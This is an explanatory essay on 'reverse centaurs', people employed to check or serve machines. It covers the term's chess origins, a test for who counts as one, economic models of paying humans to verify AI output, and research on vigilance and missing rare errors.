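# Reverse centaurs: people employed to correct and serve machines, and what it does to them

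## What a reverse centaur is

A reverse centaur is a person employed to assist a machine that does or directs the main work, at a pace the person does not set. The phrase inverts "centaur," a term from chess for a person who chooses to use a machine as an assistant and stays in charge of the work. In a reverse centaur, the machine is the head and the person is the body. The writer Cory Doctorow brought the phrase into use in 2021. He and others have since applied it to warehouse workers who keep pace with robots, delivery drivers who work under cameras, programmers who review AI-written code, and radiologists who sign an AI's diagnoses.

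These people differ widely in pay and training, but in each case a machine does or runs most of the work and still needs a person. Sometimes the person does manual work. Often they catch the machine's mistakes, and companies then speak of a "human in the loop", someone who approves, corrects or stops the output of an automated process. The term suggests a safeguard, but the evidence on whether it works as one, and on what the job does to the person, differs from trade to trade. The meaning of "reverse centaur" has broadened greatly over five years, so this section first establishes which jobs it fits.

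### The centaur in chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The following June, in León, Spain, he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a chess program before choosing a move. Kasparov called this format advanced chess. The two tied 3–3 over six games, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*.

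Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of people and programs, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary desktop computers won one against stronger players with better machines. In 2010 Kasparov drew a lesson from such results, quoted in *Effective Generative AI* (2024). He wrote that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it could beat a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, a strong player with a machine and a worse way of working. *Modeling the Centaur* reports more broadly that mixed teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. People outside chess adopted the word largely because of this record, and a systematic review, *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, still traces the idea to those tournaments.

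The record did not hold. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. History of Information describes the freestyle centaur, the model case, as a player who listens to the program's moves and occasionally overrides them. That is uncomfortably close to the job of a checker, who finds and corrects errors in machine output. The chess player differs mainly in having chosen the program and being free to ignore it.

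Doctorow has variously credited the word to "automation theorists", "AI circles" and "automation theory", but not usually to chess players. The attribution to automation theory looks weak. His 2021 post supports it with a link to an article about centaur chess, and his September 2025 post links to an earlier post of his own. Wilton noted in *centaur / reverse centaur* (2026), a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that the *Oxford English Dictionary* lacks this sense. Another member, Garson O'Toole, searched for early examples and found that the novelist Booth Tarkington had described racing drivers and stunt pilots as half man, half machine in 1929. He also found that the neurologist W. Grey Walter had imagined a "cybernetic Centaur" at a London congress in 1969. That is the closest example to automation theory, though Walter had in mind electrodes in the brain. By December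 2001 chess players on an internet newsgroup were using "centaur" for a person playing with a program's help, and one of them had to explain it to another. A 2015 magazine article credits Kasparov with coining the term, but Wilton could neither confirm nor refute that.

So the image is old and general, and the specific sense that Doctorow inverts, a person and a program working as a team, came through chess. An automation theorist may have used it earlier, but nobody on the thread found an example. O'Toole's list includes a gloomy use of the image from 1955, before the cheerful one reached chess. Robert Pollock, a lecturer, pictured a man living by "a clock-determined schedule", his imagination shackled, and supposed that he must feel like "a new kind of centaur".

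### From warehouse pickers to programmers

Doctorow writes science fiction and has worked for nearly 25 years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit. He used the phrase in *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, published in his newsletter, Pluralistic, on 17 February 2021. The earliest other use in Wilton's thread came seven months later, in a journal article by Spyridon Samothrakis.

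The 2021 post gives two examples, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the robotic warehouse. Mechanical Turk is a marketplace through which software hands out small mental tasks to low-paid pieceworkers, so the customer sees a computing service and no people. In the warehouse, robots do the carrying and travelling, which should make the work easier, but they are bad at picking assorted objects off a shelf, so people have to pick at the speed at which the robots bring the goods. Doctorow blamed power rather than automation, and argued that unions would decide which kind of centaur a worker became. Samothrakis gave a more technical reason to expect reverse centaurs. Software that manages taxi drivers is easier to write than software that drives a taxi, so a firm seeking profit will tend to automate the management and keep employing drivers.

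In April 2022 the example became the Amazon delivery driver, in Pluralistic's *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs*. Cameras watch the driver's face, software sets the quota, and Doctorow now spelled out the image: the AI is the head and the driver is the body. ("Chickenized" comes from American poultry farming, where a nominally independent farmer sells to a single processor that dictates everything from the feed to the payout.)

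Pluralistic's *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers* (2025), published that May, applied the term to programmers and tied it to the phrase "human in the loop". The post opens with a grim joke by the podcast guest Hagen Blix that the future of therapy is one real therapist minding ten ChatGPT windows. In September Doctorow published a column in the science fiction trade magazine *Locus* and summarized it in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*. The paradox is that some people describe working with AI as an ordeal while others are delighted by it. Doctorow answers that both are telling the truth, because only the delighted users decide when and how to use it. His *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, the printed version of a lecture at the University of Washington that December, paired the van driver with a radiologist who oversees a machine's diagnoses.

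The book followed on 23 June 2026, the American publication date given in Kirkus Reviews' *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. By then the term covered a very wide range of work. The publisher's description, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), applies it to a driver, a warehouse worker and a programmer. Publishers Weekly's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* lists cyclists and people with hearing aids among the book's centaurs, and assembly-line workers among its reverse centaurs, which makes the condition at least as old as the assembly line. Doctorow's slogan has barely changed since 2021. In his announcement of the book, *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (2026), he still writes that the most important fact about a technology is "who it does it for and who it does it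 to".

The definition of "reverse centaur" has changed more than the slogan has. In 2021 the term meant a system in which the machine uses the human for support. In September 2025 it meant "a machine that uses a human being as its assistant", but a few paragraphs later in the same post it referred to a particular man. By December it meant a person again. That sense has stuck, and it is the most useful one because the interesting questions are about what happens to someone in that position.

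### Two different jobs

The term "reverse centaur" covers two kinds of work. Pickers and drivers do physical tasks that the machine cannot, such as gripping an awkward object or carrying a parcel from the curb to the porch, while software chooses and times each action. Checkers look for errors in something the machine has already produced, such as a diagnosis, a program or an article. No one directs their movements, and the job takes far more attention than physical effort.

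The difference matters most when the pace is too high. A picker who cannot keep up falls behind, and a supervisor can see it in the numbers. A checker who cannot keep up can instead check less. The queue still shrinks at the required rate and the output looks the same, but the missed errors affect other people later, if they surface at all. Overwork therefore mainly harms the worker in picking, while in checking it also harms the patient, the reader or whoever runs the software. A slower pace would not fully solve the checker's problem, because people are bad at watching for rare faults even when they have time, a difficulty the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

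Some work involves both serving and correcting machines. A Mechanical Turk worker takes tasks from a queue that software controls, and the task may well be to judge whether another program's output is correct.

### A test in four questions

Almost every job involves a machine and an employer, so Doctorow's images, though vivid, don't distinguish reverse centaurs from other workers very well. Four questions work better for this.

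1. Who chose the tool? A person who picked it up can put it down again when it stops helping.
2. Who sets the pace? This covers quotas and deadlines as well as the literal speed of a conveyor or a queue.
3. What work is left to the person? It may be the part that needs judgment, with the drudgery gone, or it may be the residue that the machine could not manage.
4. Who answers for errors? If it is the worker, did the worker have the time and authority to prevent them?

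No single question is enough to identify a reverse centaur. Taken alone, the first would include every nurse, since nurses do not choose the hospital's infusion pumps. The fourth would include surgeons, who answer for their errors but control their tools. For the picker and the driver, the answers about pace and about the work left over matter most. For the checker, the combination of pace and blame matters most, because someone must vouch for output that arrives faster than anyone could judge it. Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone" and Dan Davies's "accountability sink" are names for where the blame goes in such arrangements.

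Doctorow offers a matched pair of cases, both about freelance writers, and the test is clearest when run on them.

In May 2025 readers discovered that a summer reading guide published by Hearst recommended books that a chatbot had invented. The freelancer credited with the list was embarrassed and apologetic when Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, reached him. Koebler then noticed that the freelancer was also credited with many of the other lists in the supplement, and was the author of nearly all of its 64 pages. Koebler had compiled similar lists as an intern at the *Washington Monthly*, where three interns shared the work under an experienced journalist, with support from a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer was doing the work of dozens of people, that he could not have done it without AI, and that the publisher was really paying him to take the blame.

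Under the test, the freelancer's pace strongly suggests that he was a reverse centaur, if we accept the inference from the size of the supplement. The work left to him suggests the same, since a writer with that load can do little more than assemble the text and glance over it. He also answered for the errors, publicly and by name. But Doctorow says it is unclear whether a boss told him to use AI. If he took on too much work and privately decided to use a chatbot, he seems less like a conscript and more like someone who made a bad decision under pressure. The label probably still fits, because the commission left no room for doing the job properly, but this depends on the effect of the workload, which Doctorow infers from outside.

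The second freelancer, Doctorow, wanted to quote something from a podcast but could not remember which one. He downloaded Whisper, an open-source transcription model from OpenAI, and ran it on his laptop over the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to, while he did other work for an hour or two. Then he searched the transcripts, found the passage, and played the recording at that point to check the wording. He chose the tool, nothing hurried him, and he was left with the writing. He calls himself a centaur in this case, which fits the test.

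Doctorow also checked machine output when he played the recording, so checking alone doesn't make someone a reverse centaur. His check was unusually easy, because he had only one sentence to verify and the original was a click away. On the fourth question, the first answer is the same for both men, since each writes under his own name and would have to apologize for a mistake. They differ in whether they had a fair chance to get it right.

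### A case the test does not settle

In his December 2025 lecture, Doctorow imagines a hospital that buys an AI tool to give its radiologists a second opinion. The radiologists still read about 100 x-rays a day, but when the software flags a tumor they may have missed, they look again. The hospital accepts that this might reduce the day's total to 98. Doctorow says he would be delighted with this arrangement as a patient. But he expects hospitals to dismiss most of their radiologists instead and have the rest supervise the machine.

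The second version is easy to classify, but the first is harder. The hospital chose the tool and the doctor cannot decline it, yet the doctor signs the report and is responsible for it. This suggests a reverse centaur. But the doctor still does the reading, which is the skilled part, and the employer has relaxed the pace. Doctorow's own statements also conflict on this case. In September he described centaurs as people who choose when and how to use AI, which this radiologist does not, but in December he plainly approved of the arrangement.

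Small changes would also be enough to make the doctor a reverse centaur. Suppose that after a year the second looks seldom change a diagnosis, so a manager puts the target back to 100, and later to 110, and the hospital starts asking for a written reason whenever a doctor dismisses a flag. The software and the job title are the same, but the doctor now spends part of the day serving the software, and nobody could name the date on which that began. The four questions can help track this change, but they don't establish the point at which the doctor should be called a reverse centaur.

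Delivery drivers are hard to classify for a different reason. Some in Indonesia use apps they call tuyul, which send false locations to the dispatch software so that drivers can get bookings near a train station without sitting in the traffic outside it. Pluralistic counts this as turning workers back into centaurs. On a single trip, the driver then uses one tool that the company imposed and another that drivers made, and the test gives opposite results for the two. The test works better on a particular tool in a particular task than on a whole person.

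### Older names for the same complaint

The picker and the driver are in much the same position as the factory workers Karl Marx described, though today's machines have better sensors. The *Communist Manifesto*, which he wrote with Friedrich Engels in 1848, says that the worker becomes an appendage of the machine. *Capital* contrasts the craftsman, who uses a tool, with the factory hand, who is used by the machine. Doctorow also uses the word "appendage" in the December lecture.

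In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution, keep the planning for themselves, and leave workers with fragments that are cheap to staff. This account of skill fits the warehouse well but the checker only partly. Finding a subtle fault in someone else's program takes about as much skill as writing the program, perhaps more, and Doctorow thinks senior programmers are the ones likely to catch such faults. The checker still needs the skill but loses the chance to make things.

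Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined "heteromation" in 2014 for computer systems that push essential tasks onto people and draw value from their cheap or unpaid labor, including that of ordinary users. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) described the people who label, sort and verify behind apps that seem to run by themselves. Writing of this kind deals with labor that companies prefer to keep out of sight, as does Doctorow's Mechanical Turk example from 2021.

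His later examples do not, and here the new term adds something. The freelancer's byline was printed on the page, and the radiologist's signature is on the diagnosis. If part of the job is to take the blame, the worker has to be visible, unlike a ghost. The term also covers well-paid professionals whom the older literature mostly passed over. Pairing it with "centaur" allows for people who use the same software and like it, which a theory that machines simply degrade work does not easily explain.

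The term also blurs several distinctions. It covers both the exhausted picker and the inattentive checker, who need different remedies. The picture of a machine's head on a human body makes the machine look like the boss, although a manager chose the quota and could change it. Doctorow says as much, but the picture is more memorable than the caveat. The term also confuses control with results. In chess, and in academic definitions such as the one in *The Digital Centaur as a Type of Technologically Augmented Human*, a centaur is supposed to do better than either the person or the machine alone. Doctorow's centaur only has to be in charge, and he grants that such people may choose badly. Being in full control of a tool doesn't guarantee good work, and a closely driven worker can still produce it, at least for a while.

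Doctorow also ties the idea to a forecast that AI cannot do the jobs employers give it and that the boom will collapse. A reader's review, *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, accepts his account of who controls the technology but objects to the forecast, because the faults of present models are little evidence of how far later ones will improve. The idea can hold even if the forecast is wrong, since none of the four questions is about how good the machine is. But a better machine does change the job, because it leaves the checker fewer errors to find and less practice at finding them. It may also leave the willing centaur with less to contribute, as the chess players had found by 2017.

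## The economics of paying people to check machines

In his December 2025 lecture, Doctorow acts out a sales pitch for diagnostic AI. The salesman tells the head of a hospital chain to fire nine in ten of its radiologists, saving $20 million a year, and to pay the AI company $10 million of that and keep the rest. The remaining radiologists will oversee the machine's diagnoses at great speed, and they will be blamed if it misses a tumor because they signed off on the diagnosis. Doctorow thinks investors are betting on this product and not on a second-opinion tool, which would make radiology more expensive.

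He invented the figures, but they show what the bargain depends on. While the savings in wages are obvious, the salesman leaves out the time spent checking and the errors that checkers miss.

If one in ten of Doctorow's radiologists stays and the number of patients doesn't change, each must sign 1,000 x-rays a day instead of 100. Over an eight-hour day without a break, that allows 29 seconds for each x-ray, down from nearly five minutes. Checking may well be quicker than reading from scratch, but it would have to be ten times quicker to keep up. Otherwise the hospital has to keep more than the promised one in ten, or accept signatures from radiologists who haven't properly examined the x-rays.

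The number of errors that get through is the number of x-rays multiplied by the error rate p and the miss rate m, the share of the machine's errors that the checker misses. Radiologists working alone miss tumors too, so only the extra misses count against the deal. If each one cost the hospital, say, $500,000, twenty a year would wipe out the $10 million. The radiologist's signature is worth money to the hospital because it shifts blame for these misses to the radiologist. If the radiologist takes most of it and the patient bears most of the harm, the hospital can profit from the change even if the total harm outweighs the savings.

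A more accurate machine doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors, which also depends on volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to develop. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. The supply of checkers doesn't automatically grow with volume either. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a company can't review more code just because its AI agents can write more.

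The salesman also wants the remaining radiologists to "somehow remain vigilant". People are bad at watching for rare faults, and even a worker capable of perfect attention has very little reason to use it when the machine is reliable.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

As a machine improves, careful review turns up fewer errors, so workers paid by results gain less from doing it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this the "human-AI contracting paradox" in 2025. The price of motivating these workers "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better", Cachon says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

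Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model the machine gets each output wrong with probability p. The worker chooses a level of effort e, between 0 and 1, and catches a wrong output with probability q(e). The miss rate m is therefore 1 − q(e). The final output is wrong only if the machine errs and the worker misses it, so

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

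The burden of effort on the worker, c(e), rises more and more steeply as effort increases. The chance of catching an error also rises with effort, but with diminishing returns, and reaches 1 at full effort. The employer cannot see effort and can only reward results.

Suppose the employer pays R for each correct output. The worker collects R whenever the machine was right, whether or not anyone checked. Checking affects pay only on the share p of items where the machine was wrong, and there it brings in R × q(e) on average. The worker adds effort until a little more of it costs as much as it earns:

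R × p × q′(e) = c′(e).

Here q′ and c′ are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. To keep effort at a chosen level, the employer must therefore set R in proportion to 1/p. If the machine makes a tenth as many errors, the payment must be ten times as large.

In the simplest example, q(e) = e and effort costs the worker e²/2, so the condition reduces to e = Rp. To keep effort at 0.5, the employer must pay 5 per correct output when p is 0.1, and 50 when p is 0.01. The effort costs the worker 0.125 an item in both cases. At the lower error rate, someone who approves everything unread earns 49.50 an item on average, and someone who checks with effort 0.5 earns 49.75. The employer therefore pays nearly 50 an item to offer an incentive of 0.25. The cost of catching one error rises about a hundredfold, from 95 to 9,950, because each item costs about ten times as much to check and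 is a tenth as likely to contain an error.

An employer may leave the payment at 5. Effort then falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as the machine improves, and the checker misses 95% of the machine's errors instead of half. The share of wrong items in the final output still drops from 5% to just under 1%, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the machine, and the checker now contributes very little.

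Random spot checks don't solve this, because the machine usually got the inspected item right. Yin and his coauthors also consider more elaborate payment schedules, such as a bonus that rises steeply with overall accuracy. They prove that the expected payment must still grow without limit as p falls, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p if workers are indifferent to risk. That is much slower than growth in proportion to 1/p, since going from p = 0.1 to p = 0.01 multiplies 1/p by ten but only doubles its logarithm.

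The proof requires one schedule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knew p could do better by adjusting the schedule to it. In the example where p is 0.01, a bonus of about 82 for each batch of 100 items with no errors left in it would keep effort at 0.5, for an average of only 0.50 an item. But the employer would have to learn the truth about all 100 items, and the worker would lose the bonus on about four batches in ten despite doing exactly what the employer wanted.

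The model also doesn't allow negative pay. If it did, a flat wage of 0.375 an item and a fine of 50 for each missed error would produce the same effort, because the expected fine is only 0.25. Hardly anyone would accept a fine 133 times what they earn on the item. But the threat of losing a job or a medical license works in much the same way and costs the employer little. At least on paper, employers can cheaply substitute blame for pay, and this is part of what the salesman is offering.

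Firms can also avoid this cost. Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways that follow from Bastani and Cachon's analysis: limit or delay the use of advanced AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. By the arithmetic above, this would lower the payment needed. If a machine is wrong on 1% of items, but all its errors fall within a recognizable tenth of the items, then p in that tenth is 0.1 and a payment of 5 is enough again.

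### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues also propose adding errors deliberately. The employer gives each task a small chance of being a sentinel task, on which the software gives a wrong answer and the employer already knows the right one. A worker who corrects the error gets a bonus. On all other tasks, the software runs normally and the employer pays no bonus.

A worker who approves whatever is on the screen will always fail a sentinel task. The same worker can pass most "gold" questions, an older kind of hidden check with known answers, because the machine usually gets them right.

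The worker's effort no longer depends on p. If sentinel tasks come up with probability 0.05 and the bonus is 10, effort in the simple example settles at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, whether the machine errs once in ten items or once in ten thousand. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 an item, because the worker catches half of the planted errors. The employer also pays a base wage and the cost of preparing the sentinels. Getting the same effort by paying for accuracy cost nearly 50 an item.

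Planting fake errors also changes what the worker sees. With p at 0.01, about six items in a hundred now contain an error, and the employer planted five of the six, so much of the checker's skill goes into finding deliberate mistakes.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme as a way of buying labels for statistical estimates, using data from a post-election survey and protein data. It cut the budget needed for the same precision by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. But they used simulated workers who followed the example's effort rule exactly. The tests therefore show that the scheme is efficient if people behave as the model assumes, but they don't show whether real workers would.

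Several of the model's assumptions look doubtful for real checkers. All workers are alike, and the employer knows how effort translates into detection. Workers cannot tell a sentinel from a real task, though they may soon learn to if the planted errors have a recognizable style. Errors are equally easy to catch however rare they are. Workers never "correct" an output that was right, although a nervous checker hoping for a bonus might do that often. They are also not motivated by conscience or professional pride, which presumably keep many radiologists looking. Knowledge at Wharton suggests that professional norms alone may not be enough when the AI rarely fails.

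The model's most serious omission for a reverse centaur is time. In the model, workers choose how much effort to make, and enough money will always buy more. A radiologist with 29 seconds for each x-ray may be unable to supply an effort of 0.5, whatever the pay. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the same point about Bastani and Cachon's result, noting that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity. If a quota is impossible to meet, adding sentinel tasks would mostly document the failures. Yin and colleagues caution that their scheme involves monitoring, and that anyone using it should ensure fair wages and respect workers' autonomy.

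### When passable work becomes cheap

So far the employer has wanted careful work and looked for a way to pay for it. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, let the employer give up on it. A worker in their model can work carefully, which always produces a good result, or do the minimum, which produces one only some of the time. The firm can't enforce care through a contract and can't pay a negative wage, so it has to reward good results. For care to be worth the worker's while, the wage for a good result must be at least

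(the extra effort that careful work takes) ÷ (the chance that minimal work fails).

In a "good job", the firm pays enough to get careful work. That may be well above what the worker could earn elsewhere, and economists call the excess a rent. In a "bad job", the firm pays a flat wage just high enough to keep the worker from leaving, and settles for passable work.

Fahn and his coauthors then assume that AI makes both careful and minimal work easier, but minimal work more so. This widens the gap in effort between the two, so a good job must pay a higher wage. Suppose a good result is worth 60 to the firm and minimal work succeeds half the time. The worker's effort is 30 for careful work and 10 for minimal work, until AI cuts these to 28 and 2. The lowest wage that will get the worker to take care then rises from 40 to 52, even though careful work has become slightly easier.

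The firm's next step depends on the worker's outside option, which is what he or she would get from another employer or from unemployment benefits. The table shows the example with three different outside options. The worker's gain is pay minus the cost of effort.

| Outside option | Job before and after AI | Firm's profit | Worker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | good, then bad | 20 → 23 | 10 → 5 |
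| 9 | good, then bad | 20 → 19 | 10 → 9 |
| 23 | good, then good | 7 → 8 | 23 → 24 |

With an outside option of 5, the firm gains, but the worker loses more. At 9, both lose. The firm accepts passable work and a slightly lower profit than it had before AI, because paying 52 for careful work would leave it even worse off. At 23, the good job survives. The worker already needed a wage of 53 to stay, which is more than the 52 now needed to get careful work, so the firm can keep the job as it is and even pay slightly less for it. In this example, good jobs survive whenever the outside option is above 20.

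A firm in the middle row loses from AI, but Fahn and colleagues argue that the firm often doesn't get to decide whether AI is used. With pay unchanged, a worker always gains from using a chatbot, and employers struggle to detect its use in work such as drafting or data analysis. Once staff are using one, the firm adjusts the job. So the lose-lose case fits a workplace where employees brought in the AI. The first row better fits Doctorow's scene, where management signs the contract. Fahn and colleagues note that German works councils and similar bodies can sometimes obstruct a change of that kind.

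The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI helps passable work more than careful work. Fahn and colleagues base this on studies in which AI helped weaker performers most, and the assumption seems plausible for drafting. A tool that made checking easier would instead favor careful work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes experiments in which people engaged more with the AI's output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. The result also assumes that a contract can't specify effort. If it could, AI would raise profits and leave workers no worse off.

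The problem can spread through the wider labor market. When good jobs become less profitable, firms post fewer vacancies, which leaves everyone with worse alternatives and makes the remaining good jobs harder to sustain. Unemployment benefits and stronger bargaining power counteract this. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure whether firms are redesigning jobs in this way.

Fahn and colleagues model people who produce the work themselves, but say the same logic extends to people who check an AI's first draft. For a checker, minimal work means approving whatever the machine produced, which fails only when the machine is wrong, with probability p. The wage for careful checking is then the extra effort divided by p, which matches Bastani and Cachon's result. An employer who paid that wage would make the checker rich, but it is cheaper for the firm in Fahn's model to offer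 a bad job instead.

### A stage before full automation?

The technology writer Daniel Miessler thinks reverse centaurs are a passing phase. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler (2025) praises the image and Doctorow's point about blame but rejects Doctorow's conclusions. He writes that delivery workers once drove an ordinary car. Next they will drive a mostly automated one, then an automated car will use people "just a little bit", and finally a robot will do the job alone. He places the reverse centaur about three-quarters of the way through this sequence. In his view, companies hire people only when they have no choice, so the jobs will disappear for good, and critics should be preparing people for that.

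The economics partly supports him. Knowledge at Wharton lists relying entirely on the AI as one response, and in some cases it's the sensible one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and left the uncertain ones to people. Where mistakes do little harm and the machine is nearly always right, a person who approves its output unread adds nothing, so little is lost when that task goes.

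Automating the easy cases still leaves a smaller number of people to handle the difficult ones, perhaps at the same hourly quota. And if Doctorow is right that the hospital keeps its last radiologists mainly to take the blame, it will need them, however good the machine becomes, until the law or the hospital's insurers accept a diagnosis without a doctor's name on it.

A stage can also last a long time for the people in it. Firms may give a machine harder tasks as soon as it has mastered the easier ones, and p starts high again on each new task. Checkers could then move from one task to the next for much of their careers. Miessler gives no dates for his stages, and the models above don't include any. He may well be right about where delivery driving ends up, but a driver or a hospital can't use that prediction to decide what to do in the meantime.

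### What changes when the machine is good

Miessler's second complaint is that Doctorow doesn't understand what AI can do, and here Miessler has the stronger argument. Doctorow described AI as a program that guesses the next word and told his audience flatly that it can't do their jobs. That is wrong as a general claim about the AI of 2026, which does a great deal of skilled work well, including much of the programming he used as an example. His prediction that customers will get worse products for more money rested largely on that claim and is much weaker without it.

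His sales pitch depends on a machine that is "usually right, except when it's catastrophically wrong". A bad diagnostic system would make more errors than a tenth of the staff could correct, and the hospital would soon notice. The hospital could consider leaving so few people in charge only if the system were good.

The incentive problem grows as machines improve. Suppose a careful check catches every error and takes effort the worker values at $1, while approving without looking takes none. If the machine errs once in 100 items, the check is worth making whenever an error would do more than $100 of damage. But a firm that pays by results has to offer $100 an item to get the check made, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $10,000. If the machine errs once in 1,000 items, the two thresholds rise to $1,000 and $1 million. A firm facing a $500,000 error should therefore pay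 for checks on the first machine but not on the second, even though $1 of effort on the second would prevent $500 of expected damage. Sentinel tasks could close much of this gap, if they work on real people.

Better AI can still improve results overall. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort among projects and can finish more of them if each needs less attention. When workers judge the AI accurately, a more capable one always raises total output. When they overrate it, they withdraw effort too quickly, and over some range a better AI lowers the total. Workers who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly. On this account, the effect of better AI depends heavily on whether people know how good their tools are, which is hard to track when the tools change every few months.

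*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds that a better AI can do damage even when nobody misjudges it. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, hand it to the AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. In one setting, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution bears 30% of the worker's effort. A worker too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile loses 1.4 in expected value by handing the task over, and so will hand it over whenever doing it by hand would take more than 1.4 in effort. Each time, the institution loses 2.6 in expected value and saves at most 1.5 in effort.

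If the AI improves to 70%, the worker's expected loss falls to 0.7, so people for whom the task takes between 0.7 and 1.4 in effort, who had been doing it by hand, now hand it over too. The improvement therefore lowers their success rate from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues emphasize that the change is also abrupt, because in their model a worker hands over either everything or nothing, and a small improvement in the AI can move someone from one to the other. The harm is confined to a range, because once the AI outperforms the worker, delegation raises the success rate even without a check. People who are good at checking start to gain from AI at a much lower level of accuracy, and a firm that hires for that skill may avoid the problem.

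An employer might instead have a second AI check the first. This would probably catch many errors, and Cachon suggests tools that help people audit AI output. But as *Flow-by-Flow* argues, a human reviewer still has to verify the second machine's work as long as a person is accountable. That reviewer sees only what both machines have approved, so errors are rarer and a worker paid by results has even less reason to look for them.

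## Why people miss rare machine errors

Even if an employer gave workers good reason to check carefully, errors would still get through, because people are poor at finding things that seldom turn up. Psychologists have documented three separate reasons. Attention fades over a long watch (the vigilance decrement), people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and they tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking (automation bias).

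A tired radiologist who signs off a reliable machine's diagnoses could suffer from all three effects at once, so they are easy to confuse. But rest might restore the radiologist's attention, while it would not change how rare tumors are. The oldest of the three effects, which regulators have acted on most, is also the hardest to find in real workplaces.

### Two hours with a clock

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes of a shift, and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem using an artificial clock and published his work in 1948. For two hours, Royal Air Force observers watched the clock's hand move in steps and reported each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended half-hour shifts for such work.

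Hundreds of laboratory studies followed, as did limits on continuous work. Guidance for cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and airports limit continuous viewing of baggage x-rays to 20 or 30 minutes. Yet *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that only four of 608 studies on the subject observed people doing their real jobs. One was the brief wartime report on radar. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline in performance over time, and neither did a study that let baggage screeners work for up to an hour instead of 20 minutes. The fourth found that 148 Norwegian radiologists detected slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, a relative fall of 5% over 100 cases.

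Taylor-Phillips and her coauthors then did a much larger study, using records from a trial in the English breast screening program in which 360 experts examined the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Two experts read each woman's images independently. The median reading took 36 seconds, not much longer than the 29 seconds that Doctorow's overworked radiologist would get. Experts found cancer at the same rate throughout 200 women in a row, which takes most experts more than two hours, and false alarms became rarer. Experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, while the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

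The order of the cases doesn't explain the result. In one arm of the trial, the two experts went through the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

The likely explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple error count combines: sensitivity, or how well a person can tell a faulty item from a sound one, and the criterion, or how much evidence the person wants before calling an item faulty. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the experts' criterion became stricter during a session while their sensitivity stayed the same. In England this mostly reduced needless recalls of healthy women. The Norwegian readers may have started with a stricter criterion, so that tightening it further made them miss some cancers.

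This is good evidence against a universal half-hour limit, but it is less informative about reverse centaurs. The English experts set their own pace and took breaks when they liked, so a reader who felt attention slipping could stop before it affected the results. They also examined still images, while Mackworth's observers had only one chance to catch each brief event on a clock they could not slow down. A checker with a moving queue and a quota works under conditions somewhere between the two.

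### The less there is to find

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the proportion of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). The volunteers missed more targets because they had learned that the answer was nearly always "no", not because they had lost interest after hours of watching. They gave up each search sooner and wanted more evidence before saying "yes".

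Other researchers suspected that some of these misses happened when people noticed the target but pressed "no" out of habit, as someone may after pressing it forty times. Chen and Howe report that letting people correct their last answer removed the effect in easy searches but not in harder ones. Professionals are susceptible too, including radiologists and newly trained airport screeners.

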